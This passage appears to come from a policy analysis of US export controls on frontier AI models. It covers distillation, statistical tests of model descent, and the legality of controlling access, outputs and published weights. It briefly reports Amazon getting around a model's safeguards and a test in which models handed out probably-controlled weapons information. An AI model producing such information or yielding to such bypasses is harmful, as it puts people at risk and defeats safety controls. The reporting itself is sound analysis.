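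Suppose P made S's training three to six times more efficient. Training an equally capable model without a teacher would then have taken $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost about $30 million to $60 million, instead of $10 million. P would have saved the laboratory two-thirds to five-sixths of the computing cost, less whatever it paid for P's answers. Under the January 2025 rule, S's total was $3.12 \times 10^{26}$ operations, ten to twenty times what training without a teacher would have taken. If the rule had adjusted for the measured saving instead, S would have stayed well under the threshold of $10^{26}$.

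That calculation is about general ability, and a narrow skill may take far less computation to copy. Epoch AI found that distillation saved several orders of magnitude of computation on the MATH benchmark. The old rule therefore probably overstated S's general ability, but might not have overstated its ability in one subject that its makers had set out to extract.

### What the measurements imply for the five models

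| Model | Likely result | Should officials presume it keeps P's controlled abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Pq | Nearly all of P's abilities, with some risk on long inputs | Yes |
| Pf | Most of P's abilities, and possibly more in one area | Yes |
| S | Anything from a better style to much of P's skill in a chosen subject | Only until someone tests it |
| T | Possibly close to S, if its makers chose P's answers well | Only until someone tests it |
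| G | Unknown, since it depends on what S learned and can teach | No, without a test |

The case for controlling Pq is stronger because P is large, and larger models generally tolerate rounding better. It would be reasonable to exempt a 2-bit copy made by a crude method if its maker could show that the controlled ability was gone and that a little further training would not restore it.

S has a tenth as many weights as P. DeepSeek's students with about a fifth and a twenty-fifth of R1's active weights kept 70 and 36 percent of its AIME score, so the share of P's performance that S keeps might fall between those figures. S has 100 billion weights, many more than either student, which should help. But its makers trained it from scratch instead of starting from a good base model, which may not help. A range that wide is hard to turn into a rule, so officials would do better to test S.

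The share of T's training that used P's answers is a poor guide to how much capability T gained from them. That share was only 4 percent, but it covered 330 billion tokens, about eighty times the dataset used to train DeepSeek's students. T might be nearly as capable as S if its makers put the best of P's answers at the end of training, but P may have contributed almost nothing if they scattered ordinary answers through the early stages.

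S could teach G about as well as P would have, because the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so G's distance from P does not guarantee a weaker model. G's makers can also improve it with reinforcement learning. These experiments followed only one generation of students, so officials cannot use them to estimate how quickly P's influence fades from one model to the next.

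## Whether a model's descent can be proved

A model may keep most of P's abilities and still escape a rule of inheritance because nobody can prove it came from P. Nuclear suppliers avoided this problem by presuming that plants of the same type were copies. Without such a presumption, officials need evidence of descent. They can get very good evidence when a model contains P's weights, but much less when its makers used only P's answers to train it.

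### Comparing two sets of weights

Before training begins, a program fills the model with random numbers. Training changes those numbers, but the finished model keeps traces of their starting values. Someone who fine-tunes P begins with P's weights, so Pf has traces of the same random start. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The test's *null hypothesis*, the assumption an auditor tries to disprove, is that the two models had separate random starts.

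The test examines *hidden units*, the thousands of small parts in each layer that compute one number each. Their order is arbitrary. If the program had assigned the same random starting numbers to the units in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. So when two models start from separately chosen random numbers, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than unit 900.

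The auditor takes the same layer from both models and pairs each unit in one with a unit in the other, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. The next step is to check whether the partners hold the same positions. If a layer has $h$ units and the partners in pair $i$ are $d_i$ places apart, the rank correlation is

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

The match score equals 1 when every unit pairs with its counterpart, and averages zero for unrelated models. If the models are unrelated, every ordering of the partners is equally likely, so the auditor can calculate a *p-value*, the chance that unrelated models would match at least this well. A layer with five units has 120 possible orderings, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 120. Real layers have thousands of units, and the auditor combines the results from all the layers. An auditor who accuses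 only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly accuse about one unrelated pair in a thousand, whatever data the models trained on.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and four of its fine-tuned versions, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent, below about $10^{-307}$. Four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. They also trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starts, and the exact tests produced no false positives.

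The result holds even after much further training. Llemma, one of the related models, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as were used to train Llama 2. Pf's maker added only one three-thousandth as many training operations as P's original training took, so an auditor with both files should have no trouble linking them.

The exact test requires that the two models have the same shape and were trained by ordinary methods. A second version drops both conditions and also separated related from unrelated models, but it has no mathematical guarantee on its rate of false alarms. Neither version shows which model came first. Two companies that separately fine-tune the same open model will produce a related pair, although neither copied the other. The test counts a distilled student as independent of its teacher because the student started from its own random weights.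 It would correctly report that S, T and G share no weights with P, but that would not settle whether they had learned from P.

### Cheaper tests and merged models

Officials could not run a full comparison on every public model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and more than 60 percent of its models have no documented parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a small part of each file and compares it with a library of known originals. It takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. In the main test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. With only 107 pairs, the true error rate could still be nearly 3 percent, which would produce thousands of false matches in a scan of the whole site.

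Quantization is not a major obstacle to proving a model's descent. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. At 4 bits and below, the tool cannot always tell a quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, but it still identifies the parent. An official would not need to tell them apart if export controls covered both kinds of copy.

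The tool can also estimate how much each model contributed to a merged model. For one merger of three models with published shares of 36, 34 and 30 percent, it estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. It estimated about −1 percent for their common base model, whose true share was zero. An auditor could therefore show that P supplied a third of a merged model, but could not reliably distinguish a 1 percent share from none. A control with no minimum share would cover some merged models whose descent from P an auditor could not prove.

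Several groups have since proposed stronger methods. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), Tang, Wu and colleagues track how a model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer, and report that this fingerprint survives fine-tuning, quantization and merging. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) fingerprints a model from its stored weights, without running it. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) shows that earlier weight comparisons often fail to tell one lineage from another, which is a reason to seek agreement between several methods before accusing anyone.

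### When the suspect's weights are secret

If Pf's maker sells access to the model without releasing its weights, an auditor can only test it by sending it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same short random prompts to the suspect model, its alleged parent P and a set of unrelated control models, then compares the next token from each. Suppose the suspect agrees with P on 40 percent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30 percent. If P were no closer to the suspect than that control, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a million times. The test reports descent only if P agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

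On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the test's positive results were correct, and it detected 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models detected from 56 to 77 percent, but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95 to 92 percent. With more prompts, the test picks up fainter resemblances, some of which come from similar training data instead of shared weights. With only four controls, chosen at random from that varied collection, fewer than a tenth of the positive results were correct.

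A more rigorous method needs P's training record. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model retains examples from late in training slightly better than those from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the probability a suspect model assigned to each of the original's training examples, then tested whether later examples tended to have higher probabilities. The shuffled order has no effect on an independently trained model, so the p-values are exact. They were at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The method still worked on a model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although it needed more queries.

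### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

None of these methods was built to find a student like S, but P's developer can prepare for that by marking P's answers before selling them. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half when it picks the next token. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured half. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 should, and a count of 560 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

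A student model trained on enough watermarked text learns the watermark's slight preference for certain tokens, and an auditor can look for that preference in the student's answers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on 1,200 distilled students of 24 designs. With a watermark based on runs of three tokens and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, an older detector caught 1.3 percent of the students and the paper's new detector caught 45 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a single student design, the new detector caught 96 to 100 percent of the students for each of four teachers. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) instead choose the teacher's tokens by how detectable their effect will be in a student after training. They report stronger detection for a given loss of answer quality, even when they do not know the student's architecture.

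These rates probably overstate how well the method works. S has 100 billion weights, while the students in *Watermark Basins* had at most 8.2 billion. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which further fine-tuning removed a learned watermark, and laboratories usually do a lot of reinforcement learning after distillation. T's makers mixed P's text with 24 times as much other material, which should make the watermark even fainter. The method also requires that P's developer had already watermarked the answers when it sold them, so it cannot help with past extraction.

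Even a clear detection shows only that the student trained on marked text. The student's developer might have bought the text from P, collected it from public websites, or used the output of another student that had picked up the preference. P's developer could narrow down the source by giving each large customer a different key.

### Resemblance without a watermark

An auditor can also look for signs that a student was trained on P's answers. Models generally assign higher probability to text they trained on than to similar new text, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* builds on this difference. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, add *shadow models* for comparison. They train some on the teacher's worked reasoning and others on reference answers alone, then check which group the suspect resembles. In a preliminary study with one teacher and one student design, they detected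 every distilled suspect at a 2 percent significance level.

That approach gets expensive with large models. An auditor who ranks the suspect among independent shadow models needs at least 49 of them to reach a 2 percent significance level. S cost about $10 million to train, so 49 models of its size would cost about $490 million. Smaller shadow models might work, but nobody has shown that they would give the same error rates.

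Similar style is much weaker evidence of descent, enough only to justify investigating. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. It might have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, but web pages full of those answers could have had the same effect. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the token probabilities of two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2's than those of CodeLlama, which is descended from Llama 2.

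### Subliminal learning and shared ancestry

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through unrelated data. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, and this student began to prefer that animal too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the procedure with 10,000 examples, after removing any visible reference to the trait, and measured the effect with 50 questions about the student's preferences.

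Subliminal learning is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). An inherited quirk could therefore suggest both that a student trained on a particular teacher's output and that the two share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the inherited trait from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

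This is of limited use to an export official. If the two models share a base, comparing their weights shows it with far lower error rates. S has a different architecture and random starting weights from P, so its makers could train it on trillions of P's tokens without any subliminal transfer, and the absence of P's quirks would not rule out distillation. The evidence is also imprecise, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the adapter method that most of the experiments used. If that is right, the effect may not occur in students trained in other ways.

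The finding matters more for how officials interpret other evidence. Many laboratories build on the same few open models, so two models may share weights, behaviors and hidden traits even if neither was derived from the other. Anyone alleging that one model was derived from another therefore has to rule out a common ancestor first.

| Evidence | What the auditor needs | Pq and Pf | S and T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
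| Weight comparison | Both models' weights | Strong | None | None |
| Training order | P's training record and many queries to the suspect | Strong | Untested | Untested |
| Agreement on prompts | Queries to P, the suspect and good controls | Fairly strong | A reason to investigate | Very weak |
| Watermark in P's answers | The secret key and queries to the suspect | Not applicable | Fairly strong for S, fainter for T | Untested |
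| P's account records | The developer's logs | Not applicable | Proof of purchase, not of training | None |

### What happened in public disputes

In January 2024 someone leaked Miqu-70B, a quantized model belonging to the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu-70B with Llama 2, and their results supported his statement. They again got a p-value too small for the computer to represent, while two unrelated models of the same size gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

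In June 2024, developers accused the makers of Llama3-V, a model that reads images, of copying the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The Chinese team found that Llama3-V could read ancient characters from a dataset they had never released, and that it made the same mistakes as their model. Two of Llama3-V's makers apologised and withdrew it. Shared errors on unreleased data are much stronger evidence of copying than a shared style, because an independently developed model would have had no way to learn them.

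The dispute between Huawei and Alibaba ended less clearly. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely the attention weights vary in each layer. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis disappeared from its public repository. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun the analysis, and that people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the usual range. The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but nobody established how often unrelated models score that high.

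Moonshot is accused of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, so weight comparisons have played no part in the dispute, although K3's weights are public. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes the Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. His argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had offered Fable 5 before switching it off in June, and a short final stage of fine-tuning can take days. Still, the accuser should bear the burden of proof. In late October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported similar allegations about an OpenAI model.

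### How much proof an official, a court and a foreign government need

A detector's false-alarm rate is not the chance that an accusation is wrong, which also depends on how many models really learned from P. If a share $\pi$ of models did, and the detector catches a share $d$ of them with a false-alarm rate $f$, the chance that a flagged model learned from P is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

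In the earlier example, three of forty large models learned from P. If a watermark detector works as well on these models as it did in the laboratory, then at a 5 percent false-alarm rate it would flag about three models that learned from P and two that did not, and about 61 percent of its flags would be correct. At a 0.1 percent rate, 97 percent of its flags would be correct, but it would miss more than half of the models that learned from P.

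A licensing officer could reasonably use the looser setting to decide whom to question, because an applicant can rebut the result with training records. Refusing a licence on that result alone would be unfair, since two in five refusals would go to makers who had never used P.

An American court would require stronger evidence. A civil claim has to be more likely true than not, and a criminal charge has to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. A 61 percent chance barely meets the civil standard in theory, and judges are wary of deciding a case on a statistic alone. Federal judges also consider whether other experts have tested a method and whether it has a known error rate. Zhu and colleagues' exact test would do well on both criteria for Pq or Pf. An expert testifying about S would have to admit that nobody has measured the watermark's error rate on a model that large. But a court can order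 a company within its jurisdiction to hand over emails, invoices and data files, which may settle the question without any test.

A foreign government would have to be able to check the result itself, because it has no reason to accept a finding based on weights it cannot see and a key that only P's developer holds. Tang and colleagues' fingerprints take up less than 0.3 megabytes, so the developer could share one without sharing P, but a neutral laboratory would still have to confirm that it came from P. Americans would expect the same in return. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Chinese robotics company JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling JoyIn's systems and said it was preparing a lawsuit. American officials would be unlikely to restrict an OpenAI model because of a test that only JoyIn could run.

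Governments sometimes act without statistical proof of a model's descent when their own interests are at stake. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a report that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies after a 154-page report from Anthropic mentioned them repeatedly. The regulator was concerned that the companies might be sending their users' prompts and data to Claude, and was not trying to protect Anthropic. Officials had questioned executives from several laboratories.

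### Declared training records

Governments could instead require developers to declare how they made a model. A useful record would include the base model, each dataset and its source, the amount of text that came from other companies' models, and the order of training. A developer could deposit a hash of the record with a regulator before releasing the model, so that nobody could rewrite it undetected after an accusation. The data could stay secret unless a dispute arose.

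Auditors can check parts of such a record. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a widely studied research model, was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset from the one named in its documentation (p = $10^{-60}$). That was presumably an honest mistake, but the same method could expose a false declaration. They also suggest that developers who want to keep their data private could let outsiders run the test by disclosing only part of the training order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. Weight comparisons can confirm or contradict a declared base model in minutes.

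Omissions are much harder to catch. If S's makers leave P's answers out of the list, an auditor can confirm that the listed data were used but cannot easily rule out other data. A watermark might reveal the omission for S, but probably not for T. Even if G's makers reported their data honestly, their record would stop at S, so an official tracing G back to P would need every laboratory in the chain to cooperate.

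Declarations would work best where a government already has something to withhold, such as a licence for P's weights. The recipient could agree to keep records and let officials inspect them, and officials could cancel the licence if the recipient refused. A laboratory that used false accounts to train S on P's answers has made no such agreement, so P's developer would still have to rely on account logs and any watermark it had placed in the answers.

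## Whether existing law reaches access, outputs and published weights

Even if account records prove that a laboratory trained S on P's answers, the United States needs some legal authority over those answers before it can restrict S because of them. If answering a foreign customer's question isn't an export, and the answer isn't controlled technology, the laboratory has received nothing restricted. BIS could then reach S only through the chips that trained it, or by making the doubtful argument that S is an immediate product of P itself.

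In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that treated letting a foreigner use a model as an export. It withdrew the order before any judge had ruled on it.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is particularly good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic intended it for governments and selected companies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was open to the public. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

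Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts how differently the two sides described this discovery. David Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. This one required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order applied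 even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a source familiar with the company cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic planned to restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable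 models*.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and asked the judge to cancel the directive. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its own lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the Department had the power it used.

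### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that lets the Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section (Representative Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

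The other ground is section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this. But the order also covered a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to draft contracts, and Mayer Brown know of no precedent for extending the section to every foreign person. The government could answer that a Russian officer can pose as a Canadian lawyer, but that would justify strict identity checks more easily than a worldwide ban.

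Both grounds also assume that a model is an item subject to the EAR and that giving someone access to it is an export. The Department did not defend either assumption in public. The first is easier to accept, at least for weights. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" among the forms that technical information can take, but Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, when it could not have referred to AI.

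Entry 4E091 controlled model weights, which Anthropic's customers never received, so it would not have supported the order against ordinary customers even if BIS had been enforcing it in June.

### Which versions the letter covered

The June order restricted named products instead of setting a technical threshold. Its operative sentence refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", and another passage, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Neither passage mentions modified copies, fine-tuned versions or models trained on their outputs.

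A 4-bit copy of Mythos 5 would surely still have counted as Mythos 5. It is less certain that a fine-tuned version would have, but running one means running altered Mythos 5 weights, so a cautious company would have applied for a licence. A student model that another laboratory had trained on Claude's answers would not be a Claude model on any ordinary reading. An "is informed" letter also binds only the company that receives it, so this one placed no duty on that laboratory.

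The Department's treatment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also suggests that it controls models by name, though the evidence is thin. Fortune describes Mythos 5 as the model underlying Fable 5, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls Fable 5 a weaker version of Mythos. Officials still named both models in June, and when they later allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5, they left Fable 5 restricted. If Fable 5's status had followed from its descent, the partial release of Mythos 5 should have had some bearing on it.

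A general rule could not identify models by name, because a developer can easily rename one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that the main list does not yet cover. Officials drafting such an entry would have to decide how to treat derived versions.

### Whether a query is an export

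When a customer in Paris sends P a prompt and receives a reply, P's weights stay on a server in, say, Oregon. Only the reply could have left the United States.

The government's supporters start from the law's purpose. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A foreign intelligence service that can query P gets much of the benefit of owning it.

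BIS's past statements support the opposite view. Companies have relied on three advisory opinions, which Mayer Brown say were still on BIS's website in June 2026. The 2009 opinion said that rented computing power fell outside the EAR and that the firm providing it was not the exporter of whatever its customers produced. BIS added in 2011 that such a firm did not need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintained its systems. The 2014 opinion dealt with customers who run software remotely without receiving a copy. Mayer Brown read all three as consistently treating remote access to software as not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

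According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or code.

The government might reply that a hosted model differs from ordinary hosted software because a customer who asks enough questions can reproduce much of what it does through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. An engineer can sometimes work back from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The government's argument is, if anything, weaker for distillation, because distilling P produces a different model, while decompiling a program recovers a version of the program itself.

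The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, and the bill was still pending on 30 June. Mayer Brown reasonably takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though it isn't conclusive, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt. BIS's rule of November 2026 moved away from its 2009 position on rented computing power, but that rule concerns renting chips and does not establish that a customer who queries P has received P.

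If the bill became law and BIS required a licence to query P, a laboratory that bought three trillion tokens under false names would have broken American law, and BIS could pursue it for those purchases. To restrict S itself, officials would still have to show that S fell under the EAR for some other reason.

Section 744.6 already reaches some access without calling it an export. It restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign users, and it covers services as well as goods. An American developer that knowingly answers questions for a Chinese military intelligence unit needs a licence even if no controlled item is transferred. BIS can also notify a developer that it needs a licence to serve a particular customer. This rule fits the stated worry behind the June letter much better than a ban on all foreigners. But it depends on who the customer is, so it would not cover a commercial laboratory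 with no known link to such a unit.

### When an answer is controlled technology

A model's answer can be subject to export controls because of its content. The EAR covers information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical data about weapons. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that neither definition depends on who or what produced the information. A detailed design for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it comes from a chatbot or a leaked blueprint.

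The Law Reform Institute, with help from an expert on export control classifications, asked public models from four American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapon. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not establish whether the information is accurate.

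According to Just Security, the most likely exporter of a controlled answer from a closed model is the developer, because the developer decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. Developers also cannot count on the exclusion for published information, because a model may combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and replying to one customer does not make the information public.

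Most of what S's makers wanted from P would not contain controlled technology. Suppose one in every million of their 3.3 trillion tokens belonged to an answer that did. Those answers would total 3.3 million tokens, about as much text as 25 novels, and P's developer might have needed a licence for each answer. The rest would be solved equations, working code, summaries and other text that anyone may send almost anywhere. The EAR have no rule that treats a large collection of uncontrolled answers as controlled technology just because a buyer can train a model on it.

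BIS could argue that the answers are technology for developing S. That argument works only if S is a controlled item, and since the November repeal no entry on the control list describes models. Even with a new entry, the answers would have to be "required" technology, which the EAR limit to the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. No single algebra solution is responsible for S's ability, though all 3.3 trillion tokens together might be. A developer answering one question at a time would struggle to know when its answers had become controlled.

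Rozenshtein's reading that dangerous outputs can count as "technology" is therefore a plausible basis for controlling particular answers, but a poor one for controlling student models. If student S repeats a radar design it learned from teacher P, the reply is dangerous because of the design, and it would be just as dangerous coming from a model that had worked out the same design from textbooks.

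The case is harder if S can reliably reproduce that design, because S's weights might then count as a coded copy of it, much as an encrypted file would. BIS has not adopted this theory, but the theory has some force where a recipient can extract the design on request. Its application would depend on what S can reproduce, not on whether P supplied 40 percent or 4 percent of the training.

### How publication ends control

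Weights that anyone may download and pass on freely are normally outside the EAR, and publishing them normally requires no licence. BIS long advised scientists that they could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence, because the EAR did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. The same reasoning would let a developer post P's weights without a licence.

Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might have let Anthropic avoid the June order because its models were widely available. That seems doubtful, because the exclusion requires the technology itself to be public, and although anyone could use Fable 5, nobody outside Anthropic could download it.

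Many open-weight licences also contain conditions. A term that requires large companies to pay before using a model commercially does not stop people from sharing the file, so the weights should still count as published. They probably would not count as published if the licence forbade recipients from giving them to anyone else.

### Leaks and stolen weights

A thief who copies P's weights to a server abroad has exported them, and if P is listed, has done so without the required licence. The file's status does not change while the thief keeps it private or sells it to one buyer, but it is harder to determine if the thief posts the file on an open website.

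Technology counts as "published" if the public can get it, regardless of who released it or whether they had permission. On the plain text, a stolen model posted on an open website is therefore no longer subject to the EAR. In 2015 the State Department proposed to close the same gap in the ITAR by excluding from its equivalent definition any material released without government authorisation, but it did not adopt the change. The proposal suggests that officials thought the existing wording left a gap.

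BIS could reply that Congress cannot have meant a crime to end an export control, and courts sometimes read regulations to avoid absurd results. A weaker argument is that stolen weights are never available "without restrictions", because the owner can still sue anyone who copies them. An author can also sue people who copy a book, yet a book on sale in shops is still published. No court or agency has settled the question. The thief remains liable for the theft and the original export in either case.

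Restricted weights can quickly become public. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had shared the file openly. Had the model been on the control list, Meta would, on a strict reading, have needed a licence for a file that anyone could download without one a few days later. Enforcing the control against those later downloaders would have been nearly impossible.

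The exclusion for published technology covers only the models in a family that have been made public. The table shows which files would remain subject to the EAR if only one set of weights appeared on an open website. It assumes that a new rule has listed P, that a Brazilian company made Pf and has kept it secret, and that S falls under the EAR because of the chips used to train it.

| Weights posted | P | Pq | Pf | S |
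|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's | Outside | Almost certainly outside | Probably outside | Still subject |
| Pq's | Still subject | Outside | Probably still subject | Still subject |
| Pf's | Still subject | Still subject | Outside | Still subject |
| S's | Still subject | Still subject | Still subject | Outside |

If P's weights become public, anyone can round them to obtain Pq, so there would be little point in treating a private copy of Pq differently. The status of Pf is less clear because its maker's changes are still secret. But those changes are Brazilian, and P's contribution would no longer count as controlled American content.

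If only Pq leaks, P's original 16-bit file is still unpublished, so its developer would need a licence to send that file to a friendly government, even though it is barely better than the leaked copy. BIS could avoid that result by treating the two as one technology, but the control on P would then end as soon as any good copy became public, even a leaked compressed one.

A private model built from published weights can still be subject to the EAR. If an engineer in California fine-tunes an open-weight model and doesn't publish the new weights, the EAR treat them like the weights of any other closed American model.

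### The free speech argument

Any rule requiring a licence to post weights would face a constitutional challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish, because such laws let officials suppress speech before anyone has heard it.

The leading precedents come from encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, challenged the rules that required a licence to post the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 two of three appeals judges ruled in his favour. They held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too little court review. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it could do so. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals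 court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security could outweigh that protection.

Supporters of open-weight models can draw on both cases. A laboratory that posts its weights shares its findings with other researchers, who study and test the file and publish their own results. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that creating and spreading information is speech. A ban on posting would also keep the weights from Americans, although export rules are meant to limit foreigners' access. Licensing decisions would be hard to challenge in court, a problem that troubled the judges in Bernstein. Congress has exempted BIS's export functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for such challenges.

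The most obvious reply is that people don't read weights. The judges in Bernstein relied on the fact that people read source code, and they left open whether object code had the same protection. Weights are even less readable than object code. People don't read the data in a music file either, yet a ban on publishing songs would plainly restrict speech. But a song file reproduces a musician's performance, whereas P's developer has not composed the answers P will give. Developers do shape those answers through training, but judges have been cautious about how far that makes the answers speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

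Courts have also upheld restrictions aimed at what code does rather than what it expresses. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it. A government that required a license for P because the model could break into power stations would also argue that it was restricting what the code does, and it would have a stronger interest than protecting films.

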